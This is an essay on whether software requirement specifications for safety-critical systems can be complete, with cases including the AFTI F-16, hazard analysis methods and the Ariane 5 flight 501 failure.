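John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, collected anecdotes about digital flight controls in research aircraft, including one about the AFTI F-16, a fighter modified for testing new flight-control technology. In the RISKS Digest, Ladkin cited it as a case in which the processors executed their programs correctly and the requirements were fine, but the system did not meet them. He concluded that the fault was in the design. He did not explain further, but the way the aircraft's computers worked together shows how such a case can arise.

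The AFTI F-16 had three flight-control computers so that it could keep flying if one broke down. They ran asynchronously. According to *Design for Validation*, the developers believed that synchronised computers would be more vulnerable to a single point of failure. Without a common clock, each computer read the sensors at a slightly different moment, so during a manoeuvre three healthy computers could calculate three different commands. But the system relied on disagreement between the computers to detect a broken one.

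To avoid rejecting healthy computers, the engineers had to tolerate differences of 15% of full scale, plus an allowance for how fast the signal was changing. A faulty computer could therefore move the horizontal tail by 3.75 degrees before the system rejected its command. At low altitude and high speed, the resulting jolt would have exceeded 3 g (three times the acceleration of gravity), well beyond what the specification allowed.

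The limit on jolts was reasonable, and there were three computers so that the system could survive the loss of one. The problem came from the way the designers had combined the computers, so correcting a line of code or replacing a processor with another of the same type would not have solved it.

If Ladkin's verdict on the AFTI F-16 is right, it is a counterexample to his repaired argument, because the system failed but the hardware, the software and the specification did not. A footnote in his paper says that this list of parts may be incomplete, so he could add the design as a fourth. But if he can add a part whenever the existing ones turn out to be sound, no counterexample can refute the premise, and the premise doesn't help an investigator decide where to look.

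The approach that Ladkin rejected handles the case better. If every part has its own specification, a system can fail although each part meets its own, because the parts' specifications do not together guarantee what the system's specification demands. Ladkin derived this possibility himself and said that anyone who verifies a system part by part has to address it. He was dissatisfied because it still left no place for a defective system specification, but an investigator can allow for both. Once the hardware is cleared, there are at least three explanations left:

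- The software departed from its specification.
- The parts' specifications did not add up to the system's specification, as in the AFTI F-16.
- The system's specification did not match the supposed use, as with the bicycle.

Match concerns only the last of these, so a complete specification does not by itself prevent a failure like the AFTI F-16's. The list is not exhaustive either. Rushby (1993), in *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems*, also counts improper operation and disturbances from the environment as faults, and the X-31 appears to have suffered from both.

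### Where a match is possible

For some tasks, users can say exactly what they want. The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest whole number that divides both without a remainder, so for 12 and 18 it is 6. In 1992 Robert Boyer and Yuan Yu published a computer-checked proof that a machine-code program for the Motorola 68020 microprocessor calculates it correctly. Ladkin sets out what a full proof for a physical device would have to show:

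1. The physical chip behaves as its gate-level design says (the plan of its logic circuits).
2. The gate-level design carries out the processor's instructions correctly.
3. Those instructions carry out the program correctly.
4. The program meets the written specification of a greatest common divisor.
5. The written specification matches the supposed use.

Boyer and Yu proved steps 3 and 4. A proof of step 2 was missing for this chip, but another researcher had already proved it for a different microprocessor, so Ladkin saw no obstacle in principle. Step 5 holds because the users want a number that satisfies a mathematical definition, and the specification can be that definition.

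Step 1 is about silicon, so no theorem can guarantee it. Ladkin responds that anyone who has accepted the other four steps must blame the hardware for anything that goes wrong. If the device gave a wrong answer, they would call a hardware specialist rather than a software engineer. This assigns responsibility sensibly, but it concedes much of what Fetzer said, since the chip may still break. The example supports a narrower and more useful conclusion, that engineers can sometimes close the gap between a specification and what users expect.

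A mathematical definition of the greatest common divisor can be a complete specification only if the users want the number and nothing else. A braking computer that needed the number would also need it before a deadline, from a program that did not overwrite other data in memory. Even mathematically, the definition leaves out a case. Every whole number divides zero, so zero and zero have no greatest common divisor unless the specification defines one that the users accept.

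Ladkin also discusses a parked airliner whose software is inert. If the software starts in a sound state and its state never changes, it remains sound, so any later problem must be somewhere else. The argument works because it concerns a *safety* property, which in computer science means that nothing bad happens. It does not extend to a *liveness* property, which means that something good eventually happens. The software has to act for the aircraft to fly, as its passengers want.

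### Two objections

Ladkin says that a supposed use cannot be right or wrong. It is what users expect, and engineers find mistakes in a specification by comparing it with those expectations. One could object that supposed use can then be stretched to fit any complaint. After a mishap, anyone could say they had expected the system to cope, and every specification would count as incomplete.

Mellor and Leyman argued about a similar point after the X-31 crash, according to Ladkin. Mellor held that if a system behaves undesirably, its design is at fault. Leyman, who had worked on the A320's landing gear, replied that people must use a system reasonably. Designers can make an aircraft tolerate some flying outside its limits, but cannot make it tolerate everything.

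Ladkin finds the supposed use by imagining a crash in which the pilots did everything they should, so this method already includes Leyman's restriction. The expectation is therefore that the aircraft will land safely if the crew fly it properly. This condition excludes many unreasonable complaints but does not settle the Warsaw case. The excessive tailwind supports Leyman, but the extra speed came from the airline's manual, and pilots who follow their manual can reasonably expect the brakes to work.

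Manuals, training and conduct also provide evidence of what people expected before an accident. For example, boarding an airliner shows that a passenger expects it to stop on the runway. The objection is right that supposed use has no sharp boundary, but there is little reason to count a complaint as part of it if nothing anyone said or did earlier supports it.

The objection that users may not share one supposed use is harder to answer. Suppose the airline's safety manager is so worried about reversers opening in flight that she wants them available only when the aircraft is on the runway and the signal is on. Of the behaviours in the table, she would accept 1, 4, 6 and 8, while the pilots would accept 1, 3, 6 and 8. Both would reject behaviour 5, but only the pilots would reject behaviour 4, which occurred at Warsaw.

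Ladkin allows a supposed use to be ambiguous, meaning that it defines several sets of acceptable behaviours, and calls a behaviour clearly unacceptable if it lies outside all of them. If we apply this rule to users who disagree, the specification permits one clearly unacceptable behaviour, which is not the one at Warsaw. If we instead count a behaviour as unacceptable when anyone rejects it, the specification permits two. This stricter rule seems better for safety, because one person's acceptance of a danger does not protect another person from it. But it gives everyone a veto, and the definition of match provides no way to decide whose veto should count.

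If enough people have a veto, there may be no acceptable behaviour left. Contradictory requirements already have a similar effect within specifications. According to *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, Jackson has pointed out that different specialists help write the requirements for different parts of a system, and that these requirements can easily contradict each other without anyone noticing. No system can fulfil a contradictory specification. By the subset test, however, such a specification matches every supposed use, because it permits no behaviour and therefore none that users would reject.

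A complete specification must therefore also permit at least one behaviour in every situation that may arise. In the reverser example, the controller controls neither the aircraft's position nor the signal, so the specification must permit a behaviour for each of the four combinations of position and signal. Deleting behaviours 4 and 5 would make the specification match the pilots' expectations on paper, but it would then allow the controller neither to lock nor to release the reversers when an aircraft was on the runway with the signal off.

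## Whether completeness can be reached: the arguments and the partial methods

The reverser lock was easy to survey because three yes-or-no facts allow only eight behaviours. A real landing also depends on tyres, slush, wiring and tired pilots, and nobody has a table of everything that could happen. In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) asks anyone who has listed requirements or hazards what he calls the completeness question: have you thought of everything, and if so, how do you know? Five arguments suggest that nobody can answer it satisfactorily, though some of them show only that completeness is hard to achieve, comes late in a project or doesn't last, not that it is impossible.

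### Five arguments against completeness

Sutcliffe, in *On the inevitable intertwining of Systems and Software Requirements*, argues from the openness of the environment. His target is the satisfaction argument, D, S ⊢ R, and his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers can rely on the satisfaction argument only if they know every variable in the environment that might affect the requirement.
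2. They can know this only if the environment is finite and predictable.
3. An environment that includes people is neither.
4. Where people are involved, therefore, engineers cannot guarantee that a specification will meet its requirement.

Sutcliffe's example is a navy destroyer for the second half of this century. Its mission depends on future politics, the speed and stealth it needs depend on what rival designers build, and its crew will make mistakes that nobody has listed. He accepts that formal reasoning works for a car's cruise control or a telephone exchange.

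The first premise is too strong, because an assumption can limit the effect of many variables without naming any of them. The zoo turnstile needs at least 760 milliseconds between pushes, whoever is pushing. Engineers can also allow for what people might do without predicting it. *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements* (Ladkin and Sieker, 2014) reproduces a later version of the zoo example, in which entry costs two coins and Jackson imagines a teacher feeding in forty coins while twenty children stream through the barrier. A controller designed only for the sequence "coin, coin, pass" would go wrong, but one that keeps a running balance can handle any order of events. Engineers still have to establish that the 760-millisecond minimum is guaranteed, which means thinking of whatever might shorten it. That search is hard to finish in an open environment, but this does not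 make the assumption false, so Sutcliffe's argument does not show that completeness is impossible, only that it is difficult to reach.

The computer scientist John McCarthy raised a different problem, which arises even for a single condition. For a rowing boat to take you across a river, it must have oars, the oars must be unbroken, there must be rowlocks, the oars must fit them, and a reader can always add to the list. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. Applied to domain assumptions, the argument is that an assumption of the form "in these conditions, the environment does this" is true only if nothing interferes, and that any finite list of interferences omits at least one, so no finite list of exceptions makes the assumption exactly true.

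An engineer could complete a list of assumptions by adding "and nothing else interferes", but nobody can check such a clause. "The shock absorbers compress on landing unless something prevents it" was true at Warsaw, but it would not have helped anyone. If McCarthy's second premise holds, no set of assumptions can be both exhaustive and specific enough to check. But the premise is a generalisation from examples, and it fails where a definition fixes all the conditions in advance, as in pure arithmetic. McCarthy's own remedy was to let a reasoner assume that the obstacles it knows about are the only ones, and withdraw the conclusion if another turns up. Engineers do much the same, and so give up the security of a deduction, which remains valid whatever premises are added.

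In 1982 William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued that specification and implementation shape each other. Their example was a machine that sorts packages by sliding them down branching pipes, with a switch at each branch to steer them towards the right bin. An obvious first specification requires every package to reach its bin. But packages slide at different speeds, and a switch cannot safely move while a package is inside it, so a package that catches up with the one in front may follow it to the wrong bin. The specification then has to permit some misrouting and state what should happen next. A machine that carried each package separately would not need those rules. Some requirements concern situations that the design creates, so nobody can write all the requirements before choosing a design.

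*Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification* (Jaffe and Leveson, 1989) gives a smaller example. A processor may send a warning signal that guarantees another 30 milliseconds of operation before the power fails. The software needs a specified response to that signal, but nobody can write one until the processor is chosen.

Ladkin and Sieker find the package sorter example convincing, though they note that Swartout and Balzer gave plausible reasons and not a proof. Even a proof would show only that a specification cannot be complete before design starts, and it might still be complete when design ends. In *What was Said, What was not Said*, which deals with emergency shutdown systems in the process industry, Jahanian (2025) calls an exhaustive safety specification early in a project impractical. He divides the writing into six steps so that each requirement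 is ready by the time the design needs it.

Ladkin and Sieker make an exception for the safety requirements of the plant as a whole. Harm comes from physical things such as valves and motors, not from bit patterns, so analysts can describe what the plant must not do without mentioning software. They can therefore put those requirements first. Ladkin and Sieker say the exception depends on the analysts having found all the hazards.

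The fourth argument is that a complete specification can become incomplete when the environment changes, even if nobody edits it, because the assumptions it relies on may no longer hold. Jaffe and Leveson mention a program connected to a modem that transmits at 1,200 baud. The program needs no protection against faster data until somebody fits a 9,600-baud modem. Moving a program to another location can have the same effect. British air traffic control once installed American software whose designers had not accounted for zero longitude, and the computer folded its map of Britain in two at the Greenwich meridian.

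A system can also change its own environment. Holloway and Johnson, in *Reducing Our Ignorance*, report the claim that anti-lock brakes encourage drivers to brake later and harder. Such changes don't rule out a specification that is complete when the system enters service, but they can make it incomplete later, which gives operators a reason to keep checking its assumptions.

The remaining argument is that nobody can prove a specification complete in an open environment. To prove that a specification omits nothing, an engineer would have to survey everything it might omit. Ladkin and Sieker point out that anyone trying to prove a negative faces this task, whether the subject is requirements, hazards or ways of organising a project. Mathematicians can prove negatives, such as that there is no largest prime number, because a definition settles what counts as a case. An open environment has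 no such definition. A specification written for one might still be complete, through skill or luck, but the engineers who wrote it could not prove that it was.

McCarthy's problem and the problem of proof are the most serious of the five. Both disappear once someone sets a fixed list of the things that can vary, and all the practical methods depend on setting one.

### Precise requirements and sufficient ones

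Some engineers think the pessimism is excessive. In an April 2021 discussion of Horizon, the British Post Office's faulty accounting system, on the System Safety mailing list, Ladkin called requirements specification "an unsolved engineering problem" that might remain so forever. Tockey (2021), a software consultant writing under the heading *Re: Post Office Horizon System*, disagreed. He blamed much of the trouble on English, which is ambiguous and makes gaps hard to see. If engineers instead draw diagrams of states and transitions, backed by a formal language, they can check whether each state has an arrow for every event.

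Kevin Driscoll of Honeywell objected that there were countless stories of software that met its requirements but was unfit for its purpose. He was willing to bet that in many investigations the developers would say "If we'd only known…". Tockey replied that most of them could as easily have said "If we'd only asked…".

Ladkin and Sieker repeat two cases from a paper by Jackson that support Tockey's point about English. In the first, the computer scientist David Harel found one small piece of behaviour described in three places in the requirements for a chemical plant. One passage required a message to the operator whenever the system sent the signal HOT. Another required a message if the system sent HOT and the temperature was above 60 degrees. The third required a message on the screen at maximum temperature "unless no operator is on the site except when T<60deg". Taken literally, the second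 passage adds nothing to the first, and it is hard to tell what the exception in the third applies to. In the other case, engineers translated the English requirements for an aircraft's flight guidance system into formal logic and checked them against a model of the intended behaviour. The engineers changed almost all of the requirements as a result.

Tockey, however, claimed only that completeness was largely solvable. He accepted Driscoll's point about fitness for purpose but treated it as a separate problem. His check for completeness covers only the states and events that somebody has already put into a diagram. A diagram of the reverser lock at Warsaw could have had an arrow for every combination of compressed and uncompressed legs, and the pilots would still have had no reverse thrust.

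Jaffe and Leveson distinguish completeness from sufficiency because some gaps in requirements don't matter. They call requirements incomplete if they also allow a program that behaves observably differently from the wanted one, and sufficient if the differences they leave open don't matter for the job. Suppose a program must send a signal every two seconds, give or take 0.2 seconds. One programmer times each signal from a fixed starting point, and another times it from the previous signal. Errors in the second program can accumulate, so in 18 seconds it may send ten signals while the first sends nine. The requirement allows both programs, so it is incomplete. It is sufficient for a flashing lamp, but not for two machines that have to stay in step.

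Jaffe and Leveson concede that a complete specification would be "large, tedious, and unwieldy", and suggest using hazard analysis to decide which parts need the detail. That saves effort, but engineers must already know what could cause harm to know that an omission is harmless. Holloway and Johnson list 21 basic questions about what can be known about a software system's safety, including how to assure that its safety requirements are sufficient. They report that practitioners often judge a replacement system by comparing its hazards with those of the old one. The new system passes if it controls every hazard that the old one controlled and introduces no new ones that it handles inadequately. Engineers can take the first set of hazards from the old system, but they still have to find the new ones.

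### Criteria for process control

Jaffe and Leveson worked out which gaps an engineer can find in the specification of a computer that controls a physical process by examining the specification alone. Their criteria cover internal completeness, which concerns questions that the existing requirements raise. If a specification requires the computer to warn an air traffic controller that an aircraft is too low, it probably also needs a rule for reporting that the aircraft is back at a safe altitude. The criteria exclude what they call external completeness, which concerns needs that nobody could derive from the rest of the document. For example, an autopilot may or may not control the throttle, and studying the rules for the rudder won't show which its users want.

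They write each requirement in the form

trigger ⇔ output

which means that the computer produces the output whenever the trigger occurs, and at no other time. If the triggers in a specification are C₁, C₂ and so on up to Cₙ, the set is logically complete when

C₁ ∨ C₂ ∨ … ∨ Cₙ

is always true, where ∨ means "or". Whatever happens, at least one rule then applies. If there is a rule for readings above 5, there must also be a rule for readings of 5 or less, and another for no reading at all.

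The next table applies five of the criteria to an example controller for a hot-water tank. Its only input is a thermometer, and it has two rules: it switches the heater on if the thermometer reads below 60 °C, and off if the thermometer reads above 65 °C.

| Criterion | Gap in the two rules | A rule that would close it |
|---|---|---|
| A response to every value | At 62 °C neither rule applies | From 60 to 65 °C, leave the heater as it is |
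| A response in every state | Just after startup, there is no earlier command to keep | Start with the heater off |
| A response to missing input | The thermometer stops sending readings | If 5 seconds pass after startup or after the last reading without a new one, switch off and sound an alarm |
| A response to values out of range | A reading of −40 °C, impossible in this tank, switches the heater on | Below 0 or above 100 °C, switch off and sound an alarm, whatever the other rules require |
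| A check that the environment reacts | A thermometer stuck at 20 °C keeps the heater on for ever | If the reading has not risen 10 minutes after the heater comes on, switch off and sound an alarm |

The logical test alone exposes the gap at 62 °C and the missing readings, since neither trigger is true in those cases. It misses the problem with −40 °C because −40 is below 60, so a rule applies. The test requires a separate response to impossible readings only after somebody has written down which readings are possible. Jaffe and Leveson make this point in general terms. Two rules, "if A, do this" and "if not A, do that", are enough to pass the test, so its usefulness depends on how many assumptions the engineers have stated.

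The rule for missing readings would also be incomplete without its starting time, because "if no reading arrives for 5 seconds" doesn't specify when the 5 seconds begin. The new rules also create an alarm state, and the specification has to define how the controller leaves it. If the next normal reading were enough to end the alarm, a loose wire could switch the heater on and off every few seconds. Jaffe and Leveson describe the same risk for a computer recovering from an overload, and recommend a delay before it returns to normal.

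Several of their criteria correspond to real accidents. At a steel plant, a digital thermometer's power supply burned out as workers restarted a furnace, so the thermometer kept reading zero and the controller ordered full power. The furnace should have reached its working temperature within an hour, but the program never checked whether the readings were rising, and after four hours the furnace had burned out. At a chemical plant, engineers took a computer off-line to change its software while it was counting the revolutions of a pump that fed a reactor. The computer later resumed from the old count and overcharged the reactor. On a B-1A bomber, somebody pressed the switch to close the weapons bay door while a mechanical lock held the door open for maintenance. The door closed when a worker removed the lock several hours later, and the remedy was to put a time limit on every command.

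The criteria require a response, but they cannot establish that it is a good one. According to a newspaper report that Jaffe and Leveson cite, one program responded to out-of-range values by treating them as errors, so the computer suppressed measurements of the Antarctic ozone hole for six years.

The hot-water controller also still has a gap after all five repairs. If the tank is empty, the heater warms the air inside, the temperature reading rises slowly, and every rule allows the heater to stay on until its element burns through. The rules don't check for water because the controller has no input that detects it. Jaffe and Leveson would count this as external incompleteness and leave it to an analysis of the whole installation.

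### The criteria and known errors

Robyn Lutz, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, turned the criteria into sixteen questions in plain English. Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, in *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, ask, for instance, whether the specification gives a response to out-of-range values for every input, and whether a signal that arrives before startup can affect how the software starts. Another question is whether the sensors deliver data that the software never uses, which would probably mean that somebody left out a function.

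Lutz's research on two spacecraft indicates what such a list would have to catch. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a blog post about her 1993 study, reports 87 safety-related software errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. All had potentially significant or catastrophic effects, and engineers found them only during integration and system testing. Lutz wanted to know why so many were found so late. *Targeting Safety-Related Errors During Software Requirements Analysis* (Lutz, 1993) addressed how to catch such errors earlier. Lutz, Helmer and colleagues later extended her checklist and applied it to flight instrument displays in *Safety Analysis of Requirements for a Product Family*.

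Testing a checklist on known errors overstates how well it works. Someone who knows what went wrong can usually find a question that would have exposed it, but a designer has to answer every question for every input without knowing which answer matters. Such a test can show that the questions are relevant, but not how often people who ask them in advance will notice the problem.

Atherton (2005), in *System Theoretic Framework for Assuring Safety and Dependability*, describes one such test. During aircraft integration testing, a jet engine's two control computers powered up at different moments and commanded maximum fuel flow, which produced a brief fireball behind the engine. When the pilots commanded a shutdown, the fuel valve did not close. The software had already passed extensive verification and validation, including ground tests on an engine. Atherton found about seven errors in the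 requirements, only two of them new in that version of the software.

He compared the design with a long list of Leveson's completeness criteria and found that several applied. The computers entered a ground-test mode if the engine core was not turning, but the requirements did not specify what they should do if it began to turn while they were in that mode. A request to start the engine could arrive while a computer was still checking itself, and no rule limited how long the request remained valid. The software also set the measured core speed to zero during the self-test and kept it there well after the core had begun to turn.

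Atherton concluded that the criteria covered "a significant proportion" of the errors he analysed from this and other incidents. He gave no percentage, he knew the causes before he applied the list, and Leveson supervised his thesis. His evidence is still useful because fairly simple questions would have revealed errors that a thorough industrial process had missed. Such gaps are common if NASA (2023) is right that 40% of the software errors in 55 aerospace incidents came from absent code, a category that includes missing requirements.

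### Searching for hazards

The empty tank calls for a method that looks beyond the controller. The Mond Division of the chemical company ICI developed one in 1963, called HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study. A team works through the following steps, as Ladkin summarises them from a textbook:

1. Choose a representation of the system, such as a diagram.
2. Identify the objects in it.
3. Identify the attributes of each object.
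4. Consider what would happen if each attribute, alone or with others, went beyond what the designers intended.
5. Record any consequences for safety.

At the fourth step, the team uses guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late" as prompts. "No water" comes up almost automatically if the diagram of the hot-water system includes the water level, but a diagram with only the thermometer, the controller and the heater gives the team no water level to apply the words to. Ladkin notes that choosing the representation takes skill and experience, and that the completeness question cannot be settled by HAZOP itself.

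Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that people want to prevent. Analysts draw the system as a structure of controllers and controlled processes. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long. Then they look for how each dangerous case could arise. Atherton explains that the accident model behind the method treats constraints, rather than component failures, as the basic element. This suits cases such as the AFTI F-16, whose parts worked individually but not together. Holloway and Johnson call this kind of analysis promising because it uses what investigators know about the causes of past accidents to look for hazards in advance.

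For the hot-water tank, an analyst who starts from "fire" and asks when switching on the heater would be dangerous has a good chance of thinking of an empty tank. The method does not guarantee this, because there is a short, fixed list of the ways a command can be wrong but no such list of the circumstances that make it wrong.

Verification can miss harmful behaviour that nobody thought to forbid, so Jahanian instead proposes an exploratory inspection of the finished program. One technique, Failure Mode Reasoning, analyses the code to find out how faulty inputs or parameters could cause unwanted changes at the outputs. Another runs large numbers of automatically generated tests on a simulation. Jahanian reports that in his experience both have uncovered failure scenarios missing from the specification, though he gives no figures. Both often need custom tools, and they can reveal only what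 the program does with the inputs it has, so inspecting the hot-water program would not reveal the empty tank either.

### Ontological Analysis

Ladkin designed Ontological Analysis to narrow the completeness question. One half of the method comes from a mid-1990s project with researchers in Montréal on RLP1, a mobile-phone protocol, or set of rules by which two devices exchange messages. The usual approach was to list properties that the protocol should always have and prove each one, but Ladkin objected that nobody could tell whether the list was complete.

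He started instead from a description so simple that people could see almost at once whether it was what they wanted. He calls this the UrSpec, after the German prefix for "original". For the radio link, it was a queue. The sender adds messages at one end and the receiver takes them from the other, so the first message in is the first out. If the queue holds

⟨a, b⟩

and the sender adds c, it becomes ⟨a, b, c⟩. The receiver then takes a and leaves ⟨b, c⟩. From this description it follows that messages arrive in order and that none arrives twice, and nobody has to remember to list those properties separately.

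A real radio link is much more complicated, since messages can get lost and the devices have to make up for it. Ladkin's colleague Dirk Henkel therefore wrote a series of specifications, each slightly more detailed than the last, until he reached the actual protocol, the EndSpec. For every step he proved a *refinement*, which means that the more detailed specification allows nothing that the simpler one rules out, once the added detail is ignored. He wrote about 100 pages of proofs by hand. The Montréal group used model checking, an automatic search through a system's possible states, to compare the implementation with an equivalent specification.

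With ⊆ again meaning "are all among", the result is a chain of permitted behaviours:

EndSpec ⊆ … ⊆ Spec1 ⊆ UrSpec ⊆ supposed use

Proofs establish every link in the chain except the last. If the last link also holds, the protocol's specification matches what its users expect. That link concerns a description that a first-year computer science student could read. Without the chain, somebody would have to compare the whole protocol with the users' expectations.

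A short description is easier to judge, but people can still misjudge it. Ladkin's outline of the queue has two operations, adding and removing messages, and these alone do not require the link ever to deliver anything. If the UrSpec contained nothing more, a dead radio would satisfy it. Even a rule that every message must eventually arrive would allow delays too long for a caller who needs an ambulance within minutes. Ladkin also accepts that other systems may not have such a simple description. A message channel is one of the first things computer scientists learn to specify.

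The radio-link project involved no search for hazards. That search is the other half of Ontological Analysis, and Ladkin had proposed it separately as Causal System Analysis. The analyst lists every object in a representation of the system, with the objects' properties and their relations to each other. This list, which Ladkin calls a formal ontology, supplies the vocabulary of a logical language. The analyst applies the HAZOP guide words to the vocabulary to find hazards. For every accident or hazard that the language can express, the analyst then works out its causes, proposes countermeasures, and repeats the causal analysis with the countermeasures in place. In the combined method, the analyst searches for hazards at every level of detail, so each new object in the specification raises new questions.

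For the hot-water controller, a vocabulary might describe the heater as on or off and the reading as low, normal, high or missing. That makes 2 × 4 = 8 combinations, and an analyst can examine all of them and know that the vocabulary allows no others. None of them includes whether the tank contains water. If somebody adds that property, there are 16 combinations, and the search is certain to reach the dangerous ones, in which the heater is on and the tank is empty. But the method does not supply the property, so somebody has to think of adding it.

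### Completeness relative to a vocabulary

Ladkin and Sieker consider it almost impossible to specify suitable behaviour for every eventuality, because that would take perfect foresight, but engineers can check a specification exhaustively against explicit criteria. Ladkin and Sieker call the result *relative completeness*. The criteria may be Jaffe and Leveson's, the states and events in one of Tockey's diagrams, or every hazard expressible in a given vocabulary. Ladkin and Sieker know of no proof that any two sets of criteria are equivalent, so a specification may be complete by one set and incomplete by another, and they regard which set to use as a matter of choice.

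Relative completeness is therefore weaker than its name suggests, but still useful. An engineer who lists twelve objects and their properties gives a reviewer something definite to criticise, which a claim to have thought of everything does not. Each missing item the reviewer finds leads to particular new cases. Ladkin and Sieker recommended that the safety standard IEC 61508 require such checks, since its 2010 edition had no rule that safety requirements must be consistent, unambiguous or even relatively complete.

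The completeness questions still open are whether the vocabulary has a term for everything that could lead to harm and whether the UrSpec, which is the starting point, describes what people need. No proof within the method can answer either question, because every such proof takes the vocabulary and the UrSpec as given.

The history of TCAS II, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend, shows that the remaining risk is real. Mats Heimdahl and Leveson published an analysis of its requirements for completeness and consistency in 1996. In 2002 two airliners equipped with TCAS II collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. The system had told one crew to descend and the other to climb. The first crew followed its instruction, but the second obeyed an air traffic controller who told them to descend. The accident exposed what Ladkin describes as subtle inadequacies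 in the requirements for the system's collision-avoidance algorithms.

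## Tacit requirements: why some requirements are never written

An exhaustive check covers only what its vocabulary can express, so somebody has to think of whatever is missing. A *tacit requirement* is one that holds although nobody has stated it. There are at least four kinds, and a method that uncovers one kind may be useless for another.

### Four kinds of tacit requirement

Some requirements seem too obvious to state. *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems* (Harel, Aßmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a business application that displays an error message and stops. Its developers assume that somebody will be there to deal with the message. Leaving such assumptions out keeps documents short and usually does no harm, but this one fails if a company runs the application overnight in an empty office. Harel and colleagues attribute the 1999 crash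 of the Mars Climate Orbiter to a false assumption that certain software components used the same units of measurement.

Other requirements are hard to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and riding a bicycle is the usual example. An experienced plant operator may likewise recognise a failing pump by its sound but be unable to describe that sound to the engineer specifying a monitoring system. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) describes a customer who wanted his product to preserve the shades of a wall but could only speak vaguely of "taking light into account".

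Engineers who reuse a design can also inherit a requirement or domain assumption from it. The original designers may have known it well and even documented it. *tl;dr* (2024), a paper on the limits of automating software engineering, points out that such knowledge is often hard to recover from the code and disappears when the people who have it leave. For example, programs that stored years as two digits relied on every year beginning with 19, which seemed a safe assumption when programmers first made it.

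Finally, some requirements are never written because nobody has thought of them. In one of Ferrari and colleagues' interviews, a customer and an analyst discussed the functions and safety of a smart lift, but neither mentioned that it would need certification, because neither was aware of this at the time. Another customer wanted a device for swimmers. The need to detect when the swimmer changed direction emerged only when something the customer said puzzled the analyst.

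The same requirement can be tacit in different ways for different people. One team may leave it unwritten because it seems too obvious, and its successors may then inherit the requirement without knowing it exists.

### The framework of Gervasi and colleagues

Vincenzo Gervasi and colleagues devised a framework for tacit knowledge in requirements engineering, which Ferrari and colleagues apply to conversations between a customer and an analyst. The framework classifies a piece of information, k, by whether it is *relevant* to the system, whether a given person can use it in reasoning or action (*accessible*), whether that person can put it into words (*expressible*), and whether they have done so (*articulated*).

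Ferrari and colleagues define a piece of information k* as tacit if

relevant(k*) ∧ accessible to the customer(k*) ∧ ¬expressible(k*) ∧ articulated(k) ∧ ¬accessible to the analyst(k*)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The customer can use k* but cannot express it properly. They therefore say something related, k, from which the analyst fails to learn k*. The customer with the wall fits this exactly, since k was the phrase about light and k* was the need to preserve the shades.

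Some requirements go unstated because they seem too obvious to mention, even though the customer could easily express them. An art historian who wanted a system for attributing paintings knew that many of the photographs he used existed only on paper, but he thought this irrelevant and did not mention it. The analyst assumed the photographs were digital and asked which file format they were in, and the historian replied that no digital archive existed. Ferrari and colleagues call this an "unknown known". *Unknown knowns* (Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh, 2011) had proposed the term for the case missing from Donald Rumsfeld's list of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Ferrari and colleagues use it for information that the customer could in principle express but does not pass on, and that the analyst does not know exists. This description is wider than their formula, which requires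 that the customer cannot express the information properly.

The framework needs a third person, the original designer, to account for an inherited assumption. The assumption was accessible to that designer, who may now be retired or working for another company, but today's customer and analyst may both be unaware of it. If the framework covers only the conversation between customer and analyst, the assumption looks like one that nobody ever thought of, even though it may be written in a document.

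A requirement that nobody has thought of does not count as knowledge in the framework. For Gervasi and colleagues, k is something that a person holds or a document conveys, such as a belief, a desire or a rule. Before anyone thought of certifying the lift, the customer had no belief or desire about certification. Certification was still relevant, presumably because regulations required it. But regulations do not cover everything, and it is less clear what makes a requirement relevant when no person holds it and no document conveys it.

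### Ariane 5 flight 501

The best-documented case of an inherited assumption is the first flight of Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher that broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence on 4 June 1996. The account below relies on the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The rocket measured its attitude and movement with an inertial reference system, which had its own computer. There were two identical units, one active and the other running on standby in case the first failed. Their software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, the previous launcher.

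Part of this software aligned the unit before launch by working out which way was down and which way was north. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still, so it is meaningless in flight. But it continued for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, because of a requirement more than ten years old. On Ariane 4, flight mode began nine seconds before ignition. If controllers halted the countdown just after that, a normal realignment would take 45 minutes or more, and they might miss a short launch window. Keeping the alignment program running allowed a quick restart. The Ariane 4 team used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need it, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

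The program calculated BH, or horizontal bias, which was related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. It converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. A larger value causes an error. The engineers had found seven variables at risk of such errors and protected four of them. They left BH and two others unprotected to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%, reasoning that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

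Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. The table measures time from the command to ignite the main engine.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 s | The units enter flight mode, and the alignment program keeps running |
| About 7 s | The rocket lifts off |
| 36.7 s | BH exceeds the 16-bit range in the standby unit, whose processor shuts down |
| About 0.05 s later | The active unit shuts down for the same reason and sends diagnostic data to the main computer |
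| Immediately afterwards | The main computer treats the diagnostic data as flight data and swivels the nozzles to correct a deviation that has not occurred |
| About 39 s | The rocket is at more than 20 degrees to the airflow, the boosters tear away, and the self-destruct system fires |
| 47 s | The alignment program would have stopped by itself |

In terms of the satisfaction argument, the software relied on the domain assumption that BH would stay within the 16-bit range while the alignment program ran. This was true of Ariane 4. It would also have been true of Ariane 5 if BH had taken ten seconds longer to exceed that range.

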